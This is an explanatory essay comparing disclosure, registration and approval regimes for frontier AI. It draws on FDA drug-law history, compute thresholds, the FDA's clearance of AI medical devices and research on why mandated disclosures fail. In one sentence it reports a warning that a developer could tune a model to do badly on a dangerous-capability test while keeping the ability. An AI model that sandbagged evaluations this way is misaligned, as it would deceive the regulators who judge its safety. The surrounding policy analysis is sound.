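# Disclosure, registration and approval in AI regulation, and when transparency is judged not to be enough

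## What disclosure, registration and approval each require

Governments use disclosure, registration and approval laws to control products and activities that may do harm. A disclosure law requires a firm to publish information, as securities law requires listed companies to publish their accounts. A registration law requires people to report to the state, as agents of foreign governments must in the United States. An approval law forbids an activity until the state has agreed to it. In the United States, for example, nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor without the government's approval.

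Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed disclosure, registration and approval requirements for artificial intelligence. Much of their disagreement is about whether publishing and reporting are enough when a failure could kill very many people, or whether an official should be able to refuse permission beforehand. Some of the disagreement is only about words, since lawyers, economists and aviation engineers use "certification" and "registration" in different senses.

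### Who learns, who judges, who may go ahead

Disclosure, registration and approval differ in who receives the information, whether anyone has to judge it, and whether the activity may go ahead in the meantime.

| Tool | Who receives the information | Must anyone judge it? | May the activity go ahead meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The public | No | Yes |
| Registration | A government office | No | Yes, once the filing is in |
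| Certification | A certifying body, public or private | Yes | Yes, unless a separate law forbids it |
| Approval (licensing) | A government office | Yes | No |

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, gives the clearest account of disclosure, registration and licensing for AI. It defines disclosure as making information available to the public. The information may concern an institution, such as which algorithms an agency uses; a particular system, such as what data it was trained on and how people might misuse it; or a single output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan.

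Disclosure appeals to legislators partly because they have to agree on less to require it. They can make police departments report their use of facial recognition if they agree that the public has an interest in knowing, whereas a ban would require them to agree that the technology's harms outweigh its benefits. The agency in charge does not need a deep understanding of the technology either, because it can require everything "material" and leave the firm to collect it. Much of this advantage disappears once somebody has to check whether the disclosures are true.

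Registration requires giving the information to the government. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who agree to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and before they begin the work. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison. They can start once they file, without waiting for an official to approve the filing, which is why Guha and colleagues compare registration to ticking a box.

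Organisations sometimes fail to disclose information even when the law requires it. In the 2023 draft of their article, Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database. Almost 55 per cent of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late, but officials had been unwilling to punish anyone.

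A licence permits something that the law otherwise prohibits, and an official has to decide whether to grant it. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label. Then it waits while the agency reviews them and sometimes inspects the factory.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written at length about the FDA, uses the term *approval regulation* for licensing in which the law requires tests of the product and the government can veto the product based on the results. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) proposes such a system for AI, modelled mainly on how the United States approves new aircraft designs. Some licences don't require product tests. An export licence, for example, depends on the facts of the transaction.

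Audits and liability are often discussed alongside disclosure, registration and approval. An audit systematically checks whether a system performs as claimed or meets a standard. It can be done by a firm's own staff, a customer or an outsider. Liability makes a firm pay for harm it has caused. Salvador thinks liability is too weak for AI because negligence would be hard to prove and the largest harms would bankrupt whoever owed the damages.

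Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before a product is released or harm occurs, and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. Approval is ex ante and liability is ex post, while a duty to disclose or register can apply at either time. People also loosely call rules "hard-touch" if they can stop an activity beforehand, and "light-touch" if they only require information or punish afterwards.

### An older ladder, and two meanings of certification

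The economist Milton Friedman (1962) used a different set of categories in *Capitalism and Freedom* when he asked when the state may restrict who works as a barber or a doctor. The mildest control is registration, under which people put their names on an official list and nobody can be turned away. The next is certification, under which an agency attests that someone has certain skills but may not prevent others from doing the same work. The strictest is licensure, under which practising without the state's permission brings a fine or jail.

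This ladder includes certification but has no separate rung for disclosure. Guha and colleagues examine four tools: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They don't treat certification as a separate tool, so comparing the two schemes requires care around the middle of the ladder.

Certification, as Friedman uses the term, is voluntary, and people without a certificate can still do business. His example is the certified public accountant. In most American states in his day, anybody could keep books for a fee, but only those who had passed an examination could put "CPA" after their names. Private bodies also certified products, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine did with its seal of approval.

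In aviation, "certification" means something much stronger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a "type certificate" for a new aircraft design after ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer needs it before producing and selling the aircraft. Salvador's title and the phrase "certified safe" use the word in this sense.

Both usages make sense because a certificate is only a finding that something meets a standard. A separate rule determines what people may do without one. Friedman noticed that many states had begun to reserve particular tasks for CPAs, and he wrote that this was licensure for those tasks. The examination and the title had not changed. A proposed "AI certification" would therefore amount to licensure if a company could not lawfully release its model without the certificate.

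Friedman's view of which rung is justified bears directly on the AI dispute. He argued that if the worry is that customers cannot tell a good practitioner from a bad one, certification gives them what they need, and those who still choose an uncertified practitioner have only themselves to blame. Licensing needs a different argument, based on what he called neighbourhood effects, meaning harm to people outside the bargain. His example was an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic, which harms people who never chose that physician.

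He accepted that argument but still opposed licensing doctors, because he thought professions capture their licensing boards and use them to keep competitors out. He also thought that registration tends to lead to certification, and certification to licensing, because people in the trade lobby for each step. But the one exception he took seriously in principle, a bad service that spreads disease among strangers, closely resembles the case that most worries people who want to license AI.

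### One model under each rule

Most proposals of this kind apply to *frontier models*. Salvador uses the term for any generally capable model near the state of the art. A 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which Guha and colleagues quote, uses it for highly capable models that might have abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Over time, a model can stop meeting the first definition but still meet the second. A model that was near the state of the art two years ago probably no longer is, but if it could help someone make a weapon then, it still can.

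A law needs something easier to measure than either of these, and the usual choice is a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government above a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, so a company would need nearly 13,000 such chips to finish in three months.

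The threshold is attractive because a developer can work out before training whether a planned model will cross it. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Salvador cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer could use an eighth of the computation to match a model trained with 10^26 operations, and so stay well below the threshold.

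Chips also get cheaper, so more firms can afford to cross the threshold. An agency would then have reason to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to keep catching dangerous models. Guha and colleagues point out that testing models' abilities directly is also difficult, because further training, better prompting or added software tools can give a model abilities it lacked when the regulator tested it.

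Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold and plans to release it in June. In May, its own testers find that the model gives people without scientific training real help towards a biological weapon.

If a disclosure law requires a safety report on the day of release, officials and the public learn of the report's findings only when the model is already on sale. Only the company can stop the release, and it may well do so, out of conscience or for fear of customers' reactions, press coverage and lawsuits.

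Disclosure works through the choices of the people who read it, though, and here the readers with a choice to make are mostly the wrong ones. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets bears almost none of the extra risk of a pandemic, and the people who would bear it are not being asked to buy anything. The report also tells anyone looking for such help where to find it. (Online platforms have long made a similar objection to publishing how their moderation software works.)

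Now suppose a registration law under which the company must file its test results thirty days before release. A government office learns of the danger in May. The law does not let the office stop the release, and the company may go ahead once it has filed and waited the thirty days. The office gains a month's warning, which it can use to call the company, alert the laboratories that make DNA to order, or look for another statute that would justify going to court. Guha and colleagues observe that registration does most good when it informs a decision that the government is able to make.

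Voluntary certification makes only a small difference. If an outside body tests the model and refuses to certify it, a hospital that buys only certified software won't buy it. But the company can still release the model, and the lack of certification won't deter someone planning an attack.

Under an approval law, the company has to apply to the agency, and release before the agency approves is a crime or a civil offence. The agency learns of the finding in May and can refuse, order changes and fresh tests, or permit a restricted release. It no longer has to find a legal ground to act, because the company has to make the case for release. But if the agency is slow, or wrong about the danger, it keeps a useful product from everybody.

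By May the dangerous model already exists, so a rule about release does not prevent its theft or its use inside the company. Salvador would therefore also require permission before training.

The other complication is that a company cannot publish or file information about a danger it has not found, and it may not look for one unless the disclosure or registration law also requires it to. Approval regulation does require testing, and Salvador, following Carpenter and Carson Ezell, argues that a regulator who demands more proof of safety than the firm would demand of itself gives the firm a reason to test more. More testing helps only if somebody knows which tests to require and what counts as passing. Guha and colleagues found no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk when they wrote, and they warn that a developer could adjust a model to do badly on a test for a dangerous ability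 while keeping the ability.

### The "insufficient safeguard" sentence

The May finding shows why someone might think disclosure and registration are inadequate, and Salvador supports that conclusion by quoting Guha and colleagues. As quoted in *Certified Safe*, they write that certification is often used where greater transparency to the public or the government "is deemed an insufficient safeguard against potentially harmful activity". The footnote cites page 41 of their law review article, which was then forthcoming.

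In the 2023 draft, the sentence is on page 51, and its subject is "Licensing". Page 41 has the end of the discussion of registration and the heading of the one on licensing. It also has a passage on how registration burdens small companies, which Salvador quotes elsewhere and cites to page 41, so the reference may have been copied from there. The published article of December 2024 keeps the sentence almost word for word on page 1528, with licensing still as its subject.

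The substitution does little harm in Salvador's argument, where certification means the kind the FAA issues, and nobody may sell without it. But a reader who had Friedman's sense in mind would wrongly conclude that governments respond to the limits of transparency by offering voluntary certification.

Guha and colleagues describe what governments often do. In one of their examples, a patient cannot tell beforehand whether an unlicensed doctor will operate safely. In another, a government may not take a nuclear fuel company's word about its safety procedures. It does not follow that legislators were right to require licences in such cases, or that AI is one of them.

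Salvador concludes directly from the quotation that disclosure and registration "lack teeth" and are insufficient for the risks of AI. That conclusion needs further premises, especially that the harm could be large enough to warrant more and that a regulator could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. *Certified Safe* argues for the first premise at length, but concedes that demonstrating safety is perhaps the most troubling difficulty for the scheme.

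Guha and colleagues, who wrote the sentence, do not draw Salvador's conclusion from it. They caution against a rush to heavy regulation and think that technical and institutional obstacles may make it "nearly impossible" for licensing to reduce the risks of general-purpose models. They are doubtful about licensing even as a protection against biological weapons. In a widely reported exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics and received information that included the names of candidate pathogens. Guha and colleagues reply that browsing Wikipedia turns up much the same pointers, and that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good than controls on models.

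That judgement was about the chatbots of 2023, and models have become far more capable since, so it may not hold for today's models. But the reasoning behind it still applies. A licence for models reduces this risk only to the extent that a model gives an attacker something that is hard to get elsewhere.

### Where the tools run together

Real laws do not always fit the table's categories. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing a product's costs and benefits, and it can refuse. Registration that requires the regulator's acceptance is licensing, whatever the law calls it. Guha and colleagues note that regulators themselves do not distinguish between the terms.

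Registration also serves as disclosure when the government publishes what it receives. For example, sponsors of clinical trials file with a federal database that the public can search. A disclosure rule can work much like a ban if compliance costs so much that only a few firms can afford to build the product.

Many regimes deliberately combine these tools. Every maker of medical devices registers with the FDA and lists its products, and higher-risk devices may also need approval before sale. American arms exporters register with the State Department, which gives them no right to export but is generally a condition of applying for a licence. The AI framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 also combines registration, incident reporting and licensing, all under one oversight body. It is more useful to ask of each duty in such a system whether an official may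 refuse, and what the company may lawfully do after a refusal, than to classify the whole system as registration or approval.

The power to order a recall is the hardest to classify. Salvador argues that a regulator who can force a product off the market also has de facto control over its release, and is therefore in effect an approval regulator. This is partly right, since few companies would launch a product that they expected to withdraw a week later. But a recall happens only after release and only if the agency acts, and some harm may already have happened by then. It also depends on being able to withdraw the product. The FAA could ground Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024 because airlines obey it and aircraft are easy to find. A company that runs a model on its own servers can likewise switch it off when told to. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run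 it, a recall order does not remove the copies that other people have already downloaded.

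## How American drug law moved from labels to approval

The AI Now Institute, a research group, finds in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that people who want stricter AI regulation cite the FDA more often than any other model. American drug law began as a labelling rule in 1906 and became a system of approval in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Both steps followed drug disasters, which exposed quite different gaps in the law.

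### The 1906 law and Elixir Sulfanilamide

Journalists had exposed dangerous ingredients in "patent medicines", and Congress responded with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The Act mostly regulated labels. For example, if a drug departed from its standard form, the maker had to say so on the label. Nobody had to find out whether a drug was safe, and a company could lawfully sell a poison if it labelled the poison correctly.

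In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was lethal, and that medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

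The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the remaining bottles. They searched thousands of order slips and tracked down the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. They and local officials eventually recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and all the deaths were caused by those six gallons.

The FDA could seize the drug only because it was called an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained publicly that he had to act on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

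A stricter disclosure law might have helped a little, because a label that named the solvent could have alerted a doctor who had read the journal reports. But Massengill does not seem to have been hiding anything. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that when chemists analysed the medicine the first victims had taken, they found exactly the ingredients the company had described. Even Watkins, who had more reason than any customer to look up diethylene glycol, did not know it was poisonous. Nobody had tested the medicine for toxicity, so there were no results for a label to report.

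There were also more general reasons to doubt that labels would protect patients. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist David Seidman (1977) describes an odd market in which the patient takes the drug, the doctor chooses it, and the doctor gets most of his information from the company selling it. Companies told doctors in Latin America, where the rules were looser, less about hazards than they told doctors in the United States. Seidman took this as a sign that concern for reputation was not enough to make companies candid.

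Massengill's victims were its own customers, though, not bystanders. Milton Friedman's argument about doctors would suggest voluntary certification here. The state could put a seal on tested medicines and leave people free to buy the others, but Congress went further.

### The 1938 law and thalidomide

Congress was already considering a bill to replace the 1906 law when the deaths began. Supporters and opponents had settled most of their differences, but the bill had stalled. The deaths hastened its passage, and Congress added a section on new drugs.

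Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could sell the drug unless the agency rejected the application within sixty days. This was much like registration with a waiting period, except that an official could refuse. The requirement would very probably have kept the elixir off the market, since almost any toxicity test would have shown that it was poisonous.

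The Act left two large gaps. The FDA could not require evidence that a drug worked, although it considered effectiveness informally when a drug was meant to save lives. George Larrick, a later commissioner, told Congress that if he had applied a dictionary definition of "safety", he would have had to take insulin off the market. The Act also exempted drugs that companies sent to doctors for testing, and in practice nobody supervised the tests.

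Thalidomide got through the second gap. It was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy, mainly in Europe. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey blocked the application because she thought the testing was inadequate. But by then 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and had no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies born to American women who took domestically supplied tablets in the first three months of pregnancy. *Certified Safe* gives 17, which probably includes babies of women who got the drug abroad.

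So the veto worked, though Seidman attributes this partly to luck and one official's courage. The harm in the United States came from testing, over which the 1938 Act gave the FDA almost no control.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 dealt with both gaps. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to file its laboratory results and a detailed trial plan, and participants had to consent. Before selling the drug, it had to show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They also gave the FDA 180 days to decide instead of 60.

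Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an essay excerpted on Econlib, argue that Congress used thalidomide as an excuse for a law that would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster. They have a point about the efficacy rule, since people objected to the drug's harms, not its effectiveness as a sedative. But the law's rules on trials directly address the situation of the 20,000 patients who took an experimental drug, some without knowing it.

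Applications grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. It submitted 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968. The amendments passed only in October 1962, so they probably don't explain all of this growth.

### How testing and the veto work together

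A company now tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals, then files its plan for human trials. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and Phase III trials examine safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The company submits the results in an application, known as the dossier, and the FDA bases its approval decision on the dossier. After approval the agency can require further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

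Carpenter calls this combination of required tests and a veto "approval regulation." In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give several reasons why each power is stronger when the regulator also has the other.

A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug needs results it can rely on, so it has a reason to check how companies run their trials. Companies accept its rules about trials because they cannot sell without its approval. Requiring approval has also improved disclosure. A drug's label now includes the results of the required trials, and the FDA reviews the wording before sale. In 1937 there would have been no such results to include.

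The second reason, which *Certified Safe* borrows, is that a demanding regulator gives companies an incentive to test more. It comes from a mathematical model that Carpenter and Michael Ting published in 2007. In the model, the company knows more than the regulator about its product, but both see the results of every test.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe drug passes each trial 80 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 40 per cent of the time. After one pass, the odds that the drug is safe are two to one, or 67 per cent. Each further pass doubles the odds, so after four they are sixteen to one, or 94 per cent. A company content with 60 per cent would launch after one pass, but a regulator who insists on 90 per cent would make it run four trials.

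On the same numbers, requiring more trials also keeps more safe drugs off the market. If a drug has to pass only one trial, 40 per cent of dangerous drugs reach the market and 20 per cent of safe ones do not. If it has to pass all four, fewer than 3 per cent of dangerous drugs get through, but 59 per cent of safe drugs fail at least once and never reach patients. Real trials aren't simply passed or failed, and larger ones can reduce both kinds of error, but they cost more and take longer. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider the experiments, rather than the agency's decision, the main cost of the system.

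A third reason is that drug companies expect to deal with the agency again. Because patents expire, a company earns most from its newest products and always has more of them to submit. It therefore has good reason to keep the agency's trust, which may get its drugs approved sooner.

These incentives weaken once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The AI Now Institute likewise concludes that the FDA has the most power just before a drug enters the market, and that its ability to act and its record of success both drop significantly afterwards. This is a problem for proposals to release products early and monitor them closely.

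### What the system depends on

Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs.

| Condition | How drug regulation meets it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law applies to a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same thing |
| Identifiable companies | Development is expensive and depends on patents, so it is usually clear who is developing what |
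| Tests that can measure the risks | Doctors know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will happen |
| Visible testing | Companies must notify the FDA before human trials, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part |
| Visible development and sale | Insurers pay for listed products from recognised providers, which makes a secret drug hard to sell |
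| A manageable industry, with professions to support it | Few companies work on any one disease, and doctors control prescriptions |

The approval system is an imperfect fit even for drugs. Dietary supplements and people who grow cannabis to treat themselves are at the edge of the system, and sponsors can see parts of the trial records that the FDA cannot.

Some of these conditions are products of regulation. Human trials are visible partly because the 1962 amendments made companies file their trial plans, and the standards for trials developed alongside the FDA's reviews. In an earlier draft of the same argument, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) estimates that medicine took a century or more to become able to list most of a drug's possible harms and attach probabilities to them. Congress created a veto over drugs in 1938, before all these conditions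 were in place and when nobody supervised the drugs' human trials.

This history only partly weakens the argument that approval must wait until good tests and institutions exist. The most urgent task under the 1938 law could be done with an existing test, giving the drug to animals and seeing whether they died. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets the conditions on their list yet, though they think it might later.

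### Peltzman's study and the drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure whether the 1962 amendments had done consumers more good than harm. The amendments were based on the assumption that doctors had been buying too many useless drugs because companies exaggerated their benefits. If so, Peltzman reasoned, demand for new drugs should have fallen after a few years, as doctors found out which ones did not work. He estimated demand shortly after drugs came out and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had not been wasting much money on ineffective drugs before 1962, and that the amendments therefore could not have saved them much.

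He then looked at what the amendments had cost. By his count, companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In Seidman's summary of his estimates, consumers gained roughly $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because competition was weaker. The estimated net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year.

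Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He weighed the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances, and suggested that people would probably be better off with somewhat more disasters and quicker advances. He thought Congress should repeal the amendments. Friedman publicised the findings in his *Newsweek* column.

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the fall in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline by modelling how the number of new drugs responded to growth in demand, and that relationship changed after the amendments. He later added that the FDA's judgements of importance were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list did show a significant fall.

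The officials also said they could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Seidman observes that they could instead have compared injuries from bad drugs with injuries from the lack of good ones. They saw no need to, because they denied that the law had kept any drug "known to be safe and effective" from Americans. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, since the FDA would generally regard a drug as known to be safe and effective only when it had enough evidence to approve it.

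Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, made the better objection that sales do not show whether a drug works. Peltzman's estimate of the benefits depends on doctors noticing within four years that a drug is useless. Yet Seidman himself says that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, because patients get better or worse for many reasons. If doctors could not tell, one would expect a useless but well-advertised drug to keep selling. Peltzman may therefore have badly underestimated the benefits of the efficacy rule, though this objection does not affect his figures for lost innovation.

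Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name a single important drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist, and that his case depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. But he mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than the American alternative. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

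William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had more success with the FDA because he discussed particular drugs. He compared the drugs that became available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He concluded that Britain had got useful drugs sooner and had suffered little extra harm from side effects. He wanted to keep a regulator but have it rely less on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring after release.

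There was good evidence of a blockage in at least one field, cardiovascular drugs. The FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to hold them up. In 1974 the head of the agency's drug bureau retracted its earlier statements about the lag. Wardell told the Senate the same year that the FDA had improved markedly.

Seidman also records that Alexander Schmidt, a commissioner in the 1970s, complained that he could not find one congressional hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug, but found too many to count about drugs it had approved. Reporters can photograph the victims of a bad drug, but people who die for lack of a good one usually don't know that it might have existed. An official who wants a quiet career therefore has reason to delay approval, and any agency that licensed AI models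 would probably face the same pressure.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent paper in the same tradition, argues that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is strong evidence that delaying approval can do great harm. But the companies still ran large controlled trials of those vaccines, so it is better evidence for deciding quickly than for dropping the requirement to prove efficacy.

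### Faster reviews and weaker evidence

To shorten the wait for approval, Congress has since 1992 required drug companies to pay the FDA fees, which the agency uses to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined the 1,355 new products approved from 1980 to 2022, excluding vaccines and a few other biological products. The median review took 26.6 months before the fees began and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012. For approvals in 2022 and 2023, the median was 11 months, according to *Consistency, Not Fireworks* (2024) in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

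Patients have gained less than these figures suggest, because the review is only the last part of the wait. Advisory Board (2020), summarising another study of approvals since the 1980s, reports that the time from the first clinical tests to approval had stayed at about eight years. A faster agency has therefore mostly shortened a stage that was already short, as one would expect from Carpenter and Ezell's point about the cost of experiments.

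Faster approval can also mean weaker evidence. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the drugs approved since the 2012 reform had some special designation or expedited route, compared with 49 per cent before the fees. Some of these routes let a company show an effect on an indirect measure, such as the size of a tumour, and confirm later that patients benefit. The confirmatory trials often run late. Since 1997 the FDA has also been able to accept one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two trials it used to expect.

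Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the evidence for approval has become weaker as approvals have become faster. They did not test whether the newer drugs benefit patients less, but they cite an FDA review of 22 drugs which found that Phase II results can mislead about safety and effectiveness. That finding is a reason to worry about ending testing early.

The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budget to the companies whose fees it spends, which gives them leverage over it. An AI regulator that depended on developers' fees would have the same problem, and its fees would come from far fewer companies.

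### AI in medical devices

The FDA already decides whether some AI products may go on sale, because software that reads a scan or detects an irregular heartbeat can count as a medical device. Its list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995 and grew by only ten in the first decade. The agency authorised 253 in 2024 alone, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

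Hardly any of these devices went through the kind of approval a new drug needs. The riskiest devices require "premarket approval", for which the maker submits laboratory and clinical studies, much as a drug company does. Most AI devices use a quicker route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study in the journal *Cureus* which found that 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96 per cent) had used this route.

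Under a 510(k), the maker still cannot sell the device until the FDA agrees. But the comparison with an earlier device often replaces new clinical trials, so the testing half of Carpenter's definition is much weaker. The earlier device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still earlier one. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports on a study of 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the makers said they had done no clinical performance study. Those who cite the FDA's existing approval of AI devices as a precedent for licensing frontier models should say which route they mean.

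Software, unlike a drug molecule, also changes after release. A company that significantly alters a cleared device normally has to apply again, which would be slow and expensive for a program that is retrained every few months. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed a maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again, but anything outside the plan may need a new application.

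For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it does at least as well on a fixed set of test images. The FDA reviews this plan once, before it sees any updates. This works if the maker can say in advance what will change and how to tell whether the change is safe, which is much easier for a program that does only one task.

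Almost all the FDA's experience of AI is with programs of that kind. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. In the 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA was still asking companies for information that would help it identify such devices, so the list may not be a perfect guide. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications best, since a reviewer who knows what a product is for can ask whether it works. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

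## What disclosure rules achieved in consumer and financial markets

Congress stopped relying on labels alone for drugs, but American law still relies on disclosure for many other things. Lenders must state their interest rates, doctors must explain the risks of an operation, and pawnbrokers and dog breeders must tell their customers certain facts. No regulator has to approve the loan or the sale of the dog, so researchers have had decades to find out what disclosure achieves when it is the main protection people have.

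### Whether people read, understand and use disclosures

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010; final version 2011), is a well-known attack on disclosure laws. They found several hundred duties to disclose in the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan, reviewed studies of whether such duties work, and concluded that the duties generally don't. They expanded the article into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in 2014. Summarising the book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

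The core argument is that a disclosure law works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies report them honestly and clearly, and customers read, understand and use them. As a hypothetical example, if each of six steps independently had an 80% chance of going right, all six would go right only about a quarter of the time.

Many disclosures fail because hardly anyone reads them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. The website PC Pitstop once put a clause in its licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

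Bakos and colleagues tested the theory that a few careful buyers protect everyone else, because a seller who might lose them has to offer decent terms to all. One or two readers in a thousand are probably too few to have that effect. Making the terms easier to find does not seem to help much either. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when its terms were one-sided.

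People also misunderstand what they read. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which Congress debated for eight years, makes lenders state an annual percentage rate so that borrowers can compare loans. Borrowers became more aware of the rate, but most apparently thought it applied to the original loan throughout, not to the shrinking balance, so they believed finance charges were about twice as high as they were. European guidelines call a drug's side effect "common" if it affects between 1 and 10 per cent of users. On average, patients took the word to mean about 45 per cent, and doctors about 25 per cent.

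Clearer writing would help with some of this, but not with what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. Even a person who could master any one disclosure meets far too many to master them all, including those on websites, medicines, insurance policies and repair bills. Each new duty to disclose also leaves people with less attention for existing disclosures.

Lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws because they cost the government almost nothing, appear to respect customers' freedom, and seem harmless. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to 0. When such a law fails, people tend to conclude that the disclosure needs improving. The 2008 mortgage crisis happened despite a long list of required disclosures, and Congress responded in part by making lenders disclose a revised percentage rate three days before the deal. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that lawmakers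 who have passed a disclosure law will consider the problem dealt with and avoid the harder work of finding something that solves it.

Some disclosure laws penalise the more conscientious institutions. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges and universities to publish their crime statistics. A college that encourages students to report crimes will record more of them and look more dangerous than one that does not. An AI developer that tested its models more thoroughly than its rivals would have the same problem if it had to publish everything it found.

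The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the book overreaches and ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. This is a fair objection to the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed". The earlier article is more careful, since it accepts that simple information can help people and that failure is not inevitable.

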